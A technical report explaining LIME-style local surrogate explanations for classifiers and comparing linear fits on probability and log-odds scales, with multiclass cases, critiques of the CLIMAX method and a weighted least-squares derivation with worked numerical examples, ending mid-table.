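# Explaining a classifier's prediction with a linear model of its log-odds

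## Local explanation, linear surrogates and log-odds

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single input. In machine learning, local surrogates are mainly used to explain individual outputs of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, a surrogate might help explain why a classifier labelled a comment as spam or a patient as low-risk. The explainer runs the classifier on many altered copies of the input and fits a linear model to the outputs. The coefficients of this model serve as the explanation.

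The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21,343 papers had cited LIME by January 2025. LIME fits the probability of a class. A closely related method instead fits the log-odds of the class, a rescaled probability with no upper or lower limit. The two methods are otherwise nearly the same, so this report describes LIME first.

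### Why anyone explains a single prediction

A classifier typically returns one probability per class for each input, and these add up to 1. A spam filter might give a comment 0.99 for spam and 0.01 for legitimate. A cut-off, often 0.5, then turns the probability into a label, which loses information. As the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* points out, 99% and 51% are very different answers, though both get the same label.

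A black-box classifier is one that a user can query for these probabilities without using its inner workings, which may be secret, or open but unhelpful. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, note that one can sometimes read a neural network's code and check every coefficient, and still have no idea how it made a prediction, because there are too many coefficients.

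An accurate model can still make predictions for the wrong reasons. Garreau and von Luxburg mention a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others, probably because they had received the quickest treatment. A hospital that used those scores to decide whom to treat first would have made asthmatics wait. Explanations for a few asthmatic patients could have exposed the pattern before anyone used the model.

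Ribeiro and colleagues found a milder case in a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation for one post was based on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not far above chance.

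The same authors deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier before they saw explanations of its predictions, and three did afterwards. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The students judged the same pictures both times, so a second look may explain part of the shift.

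### LIME step by step

Take an input x and the class whose probability needs explaining. (With several classes, the procedure runs once for each.)

The method begins with a choice of interpretable features, the variables that will appear in the explanation. These can differ from the classifier's inputs. A text classifier may run on word embeddings, long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, while the explanation uses one feature per distinct word, equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is gone. For images, the features are superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels, with 1 for the original patch and 0 for a greyed-out one. For tabular data, the standard software divides each numerical column into four ranges at the quartiles of the training data, and the feature is 1 when a copy's value falls in the same range as x's. In this coding, x itself is always a row of ones.

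Translating inputs into zeros and ones loses information. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no combination of present and absent patches can express. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, go further and deny that LIME performs true function approximation when the black box takes continuous inputs and the surrogate takes zeros and ones. Their objection has merit, because a feature that stays at 1 throughout one of those quartile ranges cannot reflect changes in the classifier's output within it.

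The next step is to generate perturbations, which are altered copies of x. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) give the exact procedure for text in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. If the text has d distinct words, LIME draws a number s at random between 1 and d, chooses s of the words at random, and deletes every occurrence of each. On average, a copy loses about half its vocabulary. For tabular data, as Garreau and von Luxburg describe it, the software picks one of the four ranges at random for each column, then draws a value inside it from a truncated normal distribution (a bell curve cut off at the ends of the range). A copy therefore shares, on average, only a quarter of its ranges with x, which makes the neighbourhood broad. The columns also vary independently, so some copies will combine values that never occur together in real data.

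The explainer then queries the black box on each copy z and records p(z), the probability of the class. It usually uses 5,000 copies for text and tables. These queries take up most of the running time. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, and around ten minutes for one from Google's Inception image network.

Each copy now gets a proximity weight, larger when the copy is closer to x:

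π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / h²)

D is a distance between the two rows of features. The kernel width h sets how fast the weights fall with distance, and so how large the neighbourhood is. The software divides by 2h² where this formula divides by h², which matters only when comparing widths. For text, D is the cosine distance, which for rows of zeros and ones is one minus the square root of the share of distinct words that remain. At the software's default width of 0.25, a copy missing a tenth of the distinct words has weight 0.98, a copy missing half has 0.50, and a copy missing nine tenths has 0.02.

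The tabular default is much flatter. According to the LIME package's documentation, the width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With that width, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives a weight of 0.41 even to a copy with every feature outside x's range, so distant copies still influence the "local" explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and in one of their experiments the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The textbook chapter *LIME* describes the choice of neighbourhood as the biggest problem with the method.

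What remains is the fit. The surrogate is a linear function of the d interpretable features,

g(z) = φ0 + φ1z1 + … + φdzd

and the explainer chooses the coefficients that make the weighted squared loss as small as possible:

L = Σ π(z) · [p(z) − g(z)]²

The sum runs over all the copies, and an error on a near copy counts more than the same error on a distant one. Since nobody can take in hundreds of coefficients, Ribeiro and colleagues add a penalty for complexity, in practice a limit of K non-zero coefficients. They first select K features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then estimate their coefficients by least squares. The current package selects features separately and by default uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients a little without removing any. A surrogate that reproduces the black box closely in the chosen neighbourhood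 has high local fidelity, or faithfulness, but may be quite wrong elsewhere.

The target in this loss is p(z), which Ribeiro and colleagues define as a probability, though they also allow a 0 or 1. The LIME package requires a prediction function that returns probabilities. LIME is therefore a regression method even when it explains a classifier.

The chapter *LIME* has an example in which a spam filter gives the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99. Of five shortened copies, the two that keep "channel!" also score 0.99, and the three without it score 0.17, whatever other words are missing. A linear surrogate for the probability could fit all six scores with an intercept of 0.17, a coefficient of 0.82 for "channel!", and zero for every other word. But in the chapter's table of results, the coefficient for "channel!" is 6.18. A probability can't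 change by more than 1, so this coefficient must be on another scale.

### Odds, log-odds and the sigmoid

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). A probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, or "4 to 1". The log-odds, also known as the logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds:

ℓ = ln(p/(1−p))

| Probability p | Odds p/(1−p) | Log-odds ℓ |
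|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | −4.595 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | −2.197 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.197 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.595 |

Probabilities range from 0 to 1, odds from 0 to infinity, and log-odds over all real numbers. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, and swapping p and 1−p reverses the sign. The log-odds scale stretches differences between probabilities near 0 or 1, so the step from 0.9 to 0.99 is slightly larger in log-odds than the step from 0.5 to 0.9. Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite log-odds.

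The sigmoid, or logistic function, goes the other way and turns any real number t back into a probability:

sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, passes a linear function of the features through the sigmoid. If t = β0 + β1x1 + … + βkxk and p = sigmoid(t), then 1 − p = e^(−t)/(1 + e^(−t)) and the odds p/(1−p) are e^t. The log-odds are therefore t, which makes logistic regression a linear model of the log-odds.

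In an example from UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression?*, based on data from 200 students, the fitted log-odds of being in an honours class are −9.794 + 0.1563 × the mathematics score. Each extra point adds 0.1563 to the log-odds, but its effect on the probability depends on the student's starting score. Going from 54 to 55 points raises the probability from 20.6% to 23.2%, while going from 30 to 31 points raises it only from 0.6% to 0.7%.

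The odd coefficient in the spam example is a difference in log-odds. The log-odds of 0.99 are 4.595 and those of 0.17 are −1.586, so the difference is 6.181, and before rounding it matches the chapter's figure to all six decimals given. Adding "channel!" raises the filter's output by 6.18 units of log-odds. The log-odds surrogate has an intercept of −1.586 and that one coefficient. A surrogate linear in probability and one linear in log-odds both fit these five copies perfectly because only one word matters. When several words matter, the two will generally disagree.

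### The linear model of the log-odds

Replace the probability in LIME by its log-odds and the model becomes

ℓ(z) = φ0 + φ·z + ε(z)

where φ·z is short for φ1z1 + … + φdzd and ε(z) is an error term, whatever part of the black box's log-odds the linear function misses. Nanavati and Prasad (2023), in *CLIMAX*, use this model in an explainer meant to show why a classifier chose one class and not another. They assume normally distributed errors and put ℓ(z) into LIME's loss in place of the probability:

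L = Σ π(z) · [ℓ(z) − φ0 − φ·z]²

Their version has no separate intercept φ0. With features coded 0 and 1, a copy with every feature removed therefore has fitted log-odds of zero, or a probability of 0.5, regardless of what the black box returns for it. In the spam example, the linear model would give an empty comment a probability of 0.5, while the filter gives 0.17 to every listed copy without "channel!".

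The model resembles logistic regression but is fitted to probabilities instead of yes-or-no outcomes. A statistician with yes-or-no outcomes cannot take the log-odds of each one, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, and so estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood. An explainer receives a probability from every query, so it can compute the log-odds directly and fit the coefficients by weighted least squares, which has a closed-form solution. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it more natural to match an unbounded linear function to an unbounded target, though the coefficients then no longer describe changes in probability.

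| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the input whose prediction needs explaining |
| z | a perturbation of x; in φ·z, its row of interpretable features |
| p(z) | the black box's probability for the class at z |
| ℓ(z) | the log-odds of p(z) |
| φ0, φ | the surrogate's intercept and coefficients |
| π(z) | the proximity weight of z |
| ε(z) | the error term; after the fit, its estimate is the residual |

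Before fitting the surrogate, the analyst has to decide which probabilities go into the ratio, how to estimate φ, what the error term represents, and how to handle a p(z) very close to 0 or 1. The analyst also has to consider whether a linear surrogate can be faithful around x at all, how to test the fitted one, and how to report its coefficients to people who do not think in log-odds.

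## Choosing the output to fit: probability, log-odds or a ratio of two classes

Besides the linear fits to p(z) and ℓ(z), *Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists a third option, which is to fit sigmoid(φ0 + φ·z) to p(z). The output of this surrogate always stays between 0 and 1.

The linear fit to probabilities has the most readable coefficients. A value of 0.15 means that keeping the feature adds about 15 percentage points, averaged over the neighbourhood. But a linear function is unbounded, so the surrogate can return a probability of 1.05. Few users look at the surrogate's predictions, but an impossible one is a sign that the black box is curved where the surrogate is linear, and the coefficients absorb some of that curvature.

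The log-odds fit never has this problem. With two classes and a cut-off of 0.5, either p or ℓ determines the label, because p passes 0.5 exactly where ℓ passes 0. The textbook's objection that logits are further removed from the classifier's final decision than probabilities are is therefore hard to accept in this case. The objection is stronger away from the cut-off. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the log-odds by 0.70, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 changes them by 0.04, so the first error adds about 300 times as much to the squared loss as the second. A log-odds fit therefore penalizes the same error in probability most heavily on copies about which the classifier is nearly certain, and those may be the copies the user cares about least.

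The sigmoid-bounded surrogate is fitted with errors measured in probability and can use any of the usual classification losses. Its coefficients don't relate linearly to the output probability, which the textbook calls a drawback, but the log-odds fit shares it because both surrogates are linear in log-odds and their coefficients are in the same unit. The two fits differ only in how they measure errors, which matters most for probabilities close to 0 or 1. The choice of scale therefore depends on whether the features should add up in probability or in log-odds.

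### The same four copies on two scales

Suppose a black box has two on/off features and its log-odds are exactly ℓ = 1 + 3z1 + 2z2. The explainer queries all four combinations and gives them equal weight.

| z1 | z2 | ℓ | p | Linear fit to p | p minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.783 | −0.052 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.931 | +0.052 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.901 | +0.052 |
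| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.998 | 1.049 | −0.052 |

A linear fit to the log-odds recovers the intercept of 1 and the coefficients of 3 and 2 exactly. The linear fit to the probability is 0.783 + 0.148z1 + 0.119z2. It is off by about five percentage points on every copy, explains 77% of the variance, and predicts a probability of 1.049 for the input with both features present.

With equal weights on all four combinations, each slope is the average of the feature's effect with and without the other feature. Feature 1 raises the probability by 0.251 when feature 2 is absent but by only 0.045 when it is present, because the probability is then already close to 1. Its slope is therefore 0.148. For feature 2, the two effects are 0.222 and 0.016. The features look like substitutes on the probability scale, although the black box adds their contributions before applying the sigmoid. The scale also changes their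 relative importance, since the ratio of feature 1's slope to feature 2's is 1.5 in log-odds and 1.25 in probability.

This example favours log-odds because its author built it that way, but which scale is closer to linear depends on the model. If the black box were p = 0.2 + 0.5z1 + 0.2z2, a linear fit to the probability would be exact, while feature 1 would add 2.23 to the log-odds without feature 2 and 2.60 with it.

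### In a small enough neighbourhood the scales agree

The sigmoid ties the slopes of p and ℓ together. Starting from p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), differentiation gives

dp/dℓ = e^(−ℓ) / (1 + e^(−ℓ))² = p(1 − p)

because 1 − p = e^(−ℓ)/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). By the chain rule, the slope of p along any feature is the slope of ℓ along that feature times this factor. With ∇ for the list of slopes along all the features,

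∇p = p(1 − p) ∇ℓ

As the kernel width shrinks towards zero, a linear surrogate approaches the tangent at x and its coefficients approach the slopes there, provided the features can vary continuously and the black box is smooth. Each probability slope is the log-odds slope multiplied by p(1 − p), which is positive and the same for every feature. In this limit, the two surrogates' coefficients therefore have the same signs, order and ratios. Any disagreement over ranking comes from the kernel's non-zero width. At p = 0.99 the factor is 0.0099, so the log-odds coefficients are about 100 times as large as the probability coefficients.

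Lerma and Lucas (2023) illustrate this in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* They compare p with ln p rather than with the log-odds, but the same argument applies because the slope of ln p is the slope of p divided by p. They used Grad-CAM, which colours the regions of an image according to the slopes of a class's output at one layer of the network, and the maps for p and ln p were barely distinguishable. The maps did differ with a variant that collects slopes along a series of images between a baseline and the input. These results are what the algebra predicts, though they come from one illustrative image.

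The agreement holds only within one input. The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so a feature with the same log-odds slope in both places has a probability slope 25 times smaller in the second. This is one reason to prefer log-odds. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which describes the attribution method DeepLIFT, gives an example in which two features feed a sigmoid. When the first is 50 and the second is 0, the output is practically 1 and the first receives a contribution of 0.5. When both are large and equal, the output is still practically 1 and each receives 0.25. A feature can therefore raise the log-odds more than before but receive a smaller contribution, which misleads anyone who compares explanations of different inputs.

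On/off features can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so even the nearest altered copy of a sentence lacks a whole word. As the kernel narrows, the weight concentrates on x and on the copies that lack one feature, and each coefficient approaches the change in output when that feature alone is removed. On the log-odds scale, this is close to the "weight of evidence" that Zintgraf and colleagues used in 2017. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes it, they took the base-2 logarithm of the odds with the feature and subtracted the same quantity without it, after filling in plausible values for the removed feature.

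Since ℓ rises whenever p does, sorting these single-removal effects from most positive to most negative gives the same list on both scales. But their ratios can change. At the input (1, 1) in the four-copy example, removing feature 1 lowers the probability by 0.045 and removing feature 2 lowers it by 0.016, a ratio of 2.9, compared with 1.5 in log-odds. The order by absolute size can also change if some removals raise the output and others lower it. Suppose an input has p = 0.90, and removing one word gives 0.80 while removing another gives 0.98. The first word has the larger effect on probability (0.10 against 0.08) but the smaller effect on log-odds (0.81 against 1.70). Software that lists features by the size of their coefficients would therefore order these words differently on the two scales.

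In a wide neighbourhood, even the order of the signed slopes can differ between log-odds and probability. For example, a third feature might switch a black box between two regimes, with ℓ = −2 + z1 + 3z2 when it is absent and ℓ = 4 + 5z1 + z2 when it is present. Over all eight combinations, equally weighted, the slopes of features 1 and 2 are 3 and 2 in log-odds but 0.08 and 0.31 in probability. Feature 1 has its largest effect on the log-odds where p is already above 0.98, so that effect barely changes the probability. Both rankings are valid, and the choice depends on whether an analyst wants to know what changes the classifier's stated confidence (probability) or how the score builds up inside the classifier (log-odds).

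### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, "the log-odds" could mean several things. The one-versus-rest log-odds, ln(p_a/(1 − p_a)), compare class a with all the others combined. The pairwise log-odds, ln(p_a/p_b), compare it with one other class. For an image in the original LIME paper, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. Electric guitar has positive pairwise log-odds against every other class, including 0.29 against acoustic guitar, but its one-versus-rest log-odds are −0.75. A user who takes a negative value to mean that the classifier did not predict the class would be wrong about the network's top prediction.

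Most classifiers with several classes compute a score s_k for each class and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_a = e^(s_a) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_C))

Here C is the number of classes. Suppose the scores are linear in the features, s_k = b_k + w_k·z. In the ratio p_a/p_b the denominators cancel, which leaves

ln(p_a/p_b) = s_a − s_b = (b_a − b_b) + (w_a − w_b)·z

So pairwise log-odds are exactly linear. For one class against the rest, the denominator does not go away:

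ln(p_a/(1 − p_a)) = s_a − ln Σ e^(s_k), summed over every class k other than a

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is curved unless there is only one rival class or the features affect all the rival classes' scores equally.

A small example has three classes, a, b and c, with scores s_a = 0, s_b = −3z1 and s_c = −2 − 3z2. Feature 1 lowers the score of class b, and feature 2 lowers the score of class c. When both features are 0, class c scores 2 below the other two.

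| z1 | z2 | p_a | ln(p_a/p_b) | ln(p_a/p_c) | ln(p_a/(1−p_a)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.468 | 0 | 2 | −0.127 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.844 | 3 | 2 | 1.687 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.498 | 0 | 5 | −0.007 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.946 | 3 | 5 | 2.873 |

Both pairwise columns are linear in the features. In the last column, feature 2 adds 0.12 without feature 1 and 1.19 with it. While class b is still likely, removing c hardly raises the log-odds of a. Once feature 1 has lowered the probability of b, c is the main alternative to a, so feature 2 has a larger effect.

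*Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) uses the linearity of the pairwise log-odds to explain piecewise linear models, which include neural networks with ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs and otherwise pass the input on). Such a network divides its inputs into regions, and the scores are exactly linear within each region. With d features, the pairwise log-odds in a region therefore have d + 1 unknowns, the slopes and an intercept. The method queries x and d + 1 random points in a cube around it, which gives one more equation than it needs. If a single solution satisfies all the equations, the points lie in one region and the solution is exact with probability 1. If not, the method halves the cube and tries again. On image classifiers for clothes and handwritten digits, it needed between 6 and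 11 rounds on average.

The same researchers also used LIME to fit the pairwise log-odds and compared the coefficients with the true ones, computed from the models' parameters. Ordinary least squares worked well at some perturbation distances, but the error grew when the perturbed copies fell in other regions. It also grew when the copies were extremely close to x, because probabilities near 1 then differed so little between copies that rounding hid the differences. The best distance varied with the model and the input. Ridge regression did much worse. At tiny distances its penalty reduced the surrogate to a constant, so an analyst cannot reach the vanishing neighbourhood of the slope relation simply by reducing the width.

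A user with ten classes may not want nine explanations. Cong and colleagues therefore average the pairwise coefficient vectors for class a over all the other classes:

D_a = [(w_a − w_1) + … + (w_a − w_C)] / (C − 1)

The term for a itself is zero. In the three-class example, the vectors are (3, 0) against b and (0, 3) against c, so the average is (1.5, 1.5). Least-squares coefficients are linear in the target, so a single regression on ln p_a minus the mean of ln p_k over the other classes gives the same average, provided every pair uses the same copies, weights and features.

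Averaging also has a counterpart in the DeepLIFT papers. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) notes that an input with the same weight in every class's score cancels in the softmax. It therefore subtracts the mean weight over all classes from each class's weight, giving w_a − w̄. Since D_a = (w_a − w̄) · C/(C − 1), the two methods differ only by a constant factor.

A plain average gives a very unlikely class as much weight as the runner-up. A one-versus-rest fit to the four rows of the table gives more weight to the likelier rival, so its slopes are 2.35 and 0.65, while the average ranks the two features equally. The effect is serious with hundreds of classes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated experiments by Wang and Wang that compared ways of contrasting an image's class with the others. They changed pixels slightly in the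 direction each explanation recommended, on nine networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Subtracting the plain mean of the other classes raised the class's score, as did using the score alone. Subtracting only the strongest rival, or weighting the rivals by their probabilities, raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy. For a classifier with many classes, a fit against the runner-up or a one-versus-rest fit is therefore likely to be more informative than an average over all pairs.

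An explanation can also keep the comparisons between every pair of classes. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) treats the whole set of class probabilities as one point and describes it by log-ratios. With three classes, each feature's contribution is an arrow in a plane, and the arrows together lead from a base distribution to the prediction. With more classes, the arrows need more than two dimensions and are hard to read on a page.

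People who work with neural networks call the scores s_k "logits", but with three or more classes these are not log-odds. Lerma and Lucas show that adding the same quantity to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if the quantity varies with the input. Two networks can therefore agree on every probability near x and still have very different score slopes, so an explanation of a raw score may describe an arbitrary result of training. Log-odds computed from probabilities don't have this problem, and an analyst who can see the scores can avoid it by fitting the difference between two of them.

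### Is a log-odds surrogate more "contrastive"?

Nanavati and Prasad give another reason for fitting log-odds. They argue that LIME explains each class with a separate set of scores because one linear regression cannot use the probabilities of both. Their log-odds surrogate uses p and 1 − p together, so it is supposed to explain why the classifier predicted one class rather than the other, which they call a contrastive explanation.

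The argument does not hold for two classes. Knowing p also gives 1 − p, and the log-odds depend only on p. LIME's fit also links the two classes. Suppose the best linear fit to p is φ0 + φ·z. The best fit to 1 − p on the same copies is then (1 − φ0) − φ·z, because subtracting any linear fit to p from 1 gives a linear fit to 1 − p with errors of the same size. The slopes for one class are therefore the negatives of the slopes for the other. In the four-copy example, they are 0.148 and 0.119 for one class and −0.148 and −0.119 for the other. Whatever favours one class counts against the other by the same amount, and a log-odds fit can do no better in this respect.

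The two classes' probability slopes are mirror images only if the surrogate has an intercept. *s-LIME* (2022) writes LIME's surrogate with one, but Nanavati and Prasad's equations for LIME leave it out. Without an intercept, the slopes in the example become 0.670 and 0.640 for one class and −0.003 and 0.026 for the other, so the two sets look unrelated. Log-odds coefficients change sign when the classes are swapped, with or without an intercept, because the swap only changes the sign of ℓ. This apparent advantage of log-odds over probability disappears when the surrogate includes an intercept.

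With three or more classes, each feature's slopes in the probability fits still add up to zero across the classes, provided all the fits use the same copies and features and include an intercept. This is because the class probabilities add up to 1 at every copy. The slopes in one-versus-rest log-odds fits need not add up to zero.

The slopes at a single point lead to the same conclusion. Differentiating the softmax, as Lerma and Lucas do, and collecting terms gives

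∇p_a = p_a(1 − p_a) · [∇s_a − Σ q_k ∇s_k], with q_k = p_k/(1 − p_a)

where the sum again runs over the classes other than a. The bracket is the slope of a's own score minus a weighted average of its rivals' slopes, and the likelier rivals weigh more. It is also exactly the slope of the one-versus-rest log-odds. So near x both scales contrast a with its rivals, in the same proportions. The probability-weighted contrast that Eriksson and colleagues tested is this same bracket, and they obtained it by working back from the softmax probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves an equivalent result for Grad-CAM: the heatmap for a class's probability is a weighted sum of differences between the score heatmap of that class and those of the others.

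The raw score is the output that fails to contrast the classes. Eriksson and colleagues measured this on bird photographs in which the classifier gave the runner-up a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favouring the runner-up and blurred the rest. This raised the runner-up's share between the top two classes from 0.288 to 0.461 when the heatmap came from the raw score, and to 0.759 when it came from the probability. The probability heatmaps for the top two classes were also nearly complementary.

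Nanavati and Prasad offer complementary regions as their main evidence of contrast. In their pictures of handwritten digits, the upper half of a 3 supports "3" and is neutral for "5". They also show text examples in which their scores differ more from word to word than LIME's do. But log-odds coefficients are larger to begin with (3 against 0.148 in the four-copy example), so the wider gaps may only reflect a change of unit. They report no numerical measure of contrast. Their numerical comparison with LIME measures how consistently repeated runs pick the same top features, and it does not use the log-odds fit. It uses a version that minimises cross-entropy (a loss for sigmoid-bounded surrogates), drops the proximity weights, and draws extra copies until the classes are balanced. Any of these changes could explain a difference from LIME.

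The balancing may be the most useful part. If the classifier puts every copy firmly in one class, the explainer can't show what would have moved the input to another class, whatever scale it uses. Copies from both sides of the boundary supply that information, and LIME could use them just as well.

A linear fit to ln(p_a/p_b) directly answers the question "why a and not b?" In the three-class example, this fit gives feature 1 a coefficient of 3 and feature 2, which bears only on class c, a coefficient of 0. The one-versus-rest fit gives feature 2 a coefficient of 0.65, and the linear fit to p_a gives it 0.07. An analyst who prefers to stay in probabilities can fit p_a − p_b, whose slopes are the differences between the two classes' slopes. This fit also contrasts a with b, but a third class can still affect it, because when a feature lowers the probability of c, the probabilities of a and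 b usually rise by unequal amounts.

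## Fitting the log-odds by weighted least squares

For any choice of probability ratio, the analyst estimates the coefficients by linear regression, with one data point per altered copy. Nanavati and Prasad call their regression L-CLIMAX, short for Logistic CLIMAX, and derive it in a brief lemma. The derivation has two gaps, both easy to repair. The weights it uses do not follow from the error variance it assumes, and the surrogate has no intercept.

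### From a logistic model to a weighted loss

The lemma starts from a surrogate that returns a probability, sigmoid(φ·z). If this surrogate matched the black box exactly at the copy z_i, inverting the sigmoid would give

φ·z_i = ℓ(z_i)

A handful of coefficients will rarely satisfy this equation at thousands of copies. Nanavati and Prasad therefore add their normally distributed error, with a mean of zero and the same variance σ² at every copy:

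ℓ(z_i) = φ·z_i + ε_i, with ε_i ~ N(0, σ²)

They then take LIME's weighted loss on the log-odds and add a ridge penalty, which charges for large coefficients:

L = Σ π(z_i) · [ℓ(z_i) − φ·z_i]² + λ(φ1² + … + φd²)

The lemma is more a series of modelling choices than a theorem. The most important choice is to add the error after inverting the sigmoid, because the errors are then in log-odds and the problem stays linear in φ. With a normal error on the probability itself, the same reasoning would lead to least squares on sigmoid(φ·z), which has no closed-form solution. (CE-CLIMAX, their cross-entropy version, keeps the sigmoid.)

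### The closed form

The loss is quadratic in the coefficients, so it has an explicit minimum:

φ̂ = (ZΠZᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ZΠℓ

With n copies and d features, the symbols are:

| Symbol | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Z | d × n | the interpretable features, one column per copy |
| Zᵀ | n × d | the same table with rows and columns swapped |
| Π | n × n | the proximity weights on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere |
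| ℓ | n × 1 | the black box's log-odds at the copies |
| λ | one number | the strength of the ridge penalty |
| I | d × d | the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere |
| φ̂ | d × 1 | the estimated coefficients |

We derive the formula by setting the derivative of L with respect to each coefficient to zero. This gives d linear equations in d unknowns, (ZΠZᵀ + λI)φ = ZΠℓ, which we solve by multiplying both sides by the inverse of ZΠZᵀ + λI.

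When features are coded 0 and 1, the entry of ZΠZᵀ in row j and column k is the total weight of the copies that keep both features j and k. The jth entry of ZΠℓ is the weighted sum of the log-odds over the copies that keep feature j. Nanavati and Prasad put the copies in the columns of Z here but in the rows in their formula for LIME, so it is worth checking Z's orientation before implementing the formula.

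Without the penalty, the inverse exists only if the copies vary enough to separate the features' effects. If the explainer always removes two words together, their rows in Z are identical, and least squares cannot determine how much each word contributes. Any positive λ makes the inverse exist and gives the two words equal coefficients, but this equality comes from the penalty rather than the black box.

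Everything to the left of ℓ in the formula depends only on the copies, the weights and λ, so fitting a different quantity only requires replacing ℓ. An analyst who stores the probabilities can therefore fit p, the one-versus-rest log-odds and any pairwise log-odds without querying the black box again.

### The variance that the weights imply

Maximum likelihood picks the coefficients under which the observed log-odds would be most probable. Write r_i for the error ℓ(z_i) − φ·z_i and v_i for its variance. If the errors are independent and normal, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

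−½ Σ [ln v_i + r_i²/v_i]

Nanavati and Prasad assume that v_i = σ² for every copy. Maximising the log-likelihood then means minimising Σ r_i², the unweighted sum of squares, in which a copy that has lost nine words in ten counts as much as x itself. The proximity weights come from LIME's loss, which enters later in the lemma, rather than from their error model.

For the weighted loss to be the maximum-likelihood one, the variance has to be

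v_i = σ²/π(z_i)

because r_i²/v_i is then π(z_i)r_i²/σ². So the weights imply that the surrogate's errors grow with distance from x. With LIME's default kernel for text, a copy that has lost half its distinct words has twice the error variance of x, and a copy that has lost nine tenths has about 42 times as much.

An analyst can also use the weights without assuming anything about variances. π(z) is then how much an error at z matters, and the fit minimises the weighted sum of squared errors. Both interpretations give the same coefficients but different error bars, which depend on what ε(z) is.

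Without a penalty, only the ratios between weights matter, so multiplying them all by ten leaves the coefficients unchanged. With a ridge penalty, the same scaling has the same effect as dividing λ by ten.

### Adding the intercept

Without an intercept, the surrogate always returns a probability of 0.5 for an input with every feature removed. Ribeiro and colleagues also write LIME's surrogate without an intercept, which would force the probability for that input to zero, but their software fits one.

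Adding a row of ones to the top of Z and φ0 to the top of φ gives the closed form an intercept. If the penalty λI only grows by one row and one column to match, ridge also shrinks φ0 and pulls the fitted log-odds towards zero, which is a probability of 0.5. That target is arbitrary, since a classifier might give nearly every copy a probability above 0.9. Setting the first diagonal entry of I to zero leaves the intercept unpenalized, so ridge pulls the predictions towards the weighted average of the log-odds instead.

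### An example with an interaction

Suppose the black box has two on/off features and its log-odds are

ℓ = 1 + 3z1 + 2z2 − 2z1z2

The last term is a negative interaction, so each feature adds less when the other is present. The explained input is (1, 1). The explainer queries the classifier once for each combination of features and halves a copy's weight for each missing feature. The copy (1, 1) has log-odds of 4 and a weight of 1, (1, 0) has 4 and 0.5, (0, 1) has 3 and 0.5, and (0, 0) has 1 and 0.25.

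With an intercept and no penalty, the equations are

2.25φ0 + 1.5φ1 + 1.5φ2 = 7.75

1.5φ0 + 1.5φ1 + φ2 = 6

1.5φ0 + φ1 + 1.5φ2 = 5.5

In the first equation, 2.25 is the total weight of the four copies, and 7.75 is the weighted sum of their log-odds. Subtracting the third equation from the second gives φ1 − φ2 = 1, and solving all three equations gives φ0 ≈ 1.889, φ1 ≈ 1.667 and φ2 ≈ 0.667.

| z1 | z2 | Weight | ℓ | Fitted ℓ | ℓ minus fit | p | Fitted p |
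|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4.222 | −0.222 | 0.982 | 0.986 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.556 | +0.444 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.556 | +0.444 | 0.953 | 0.928 |
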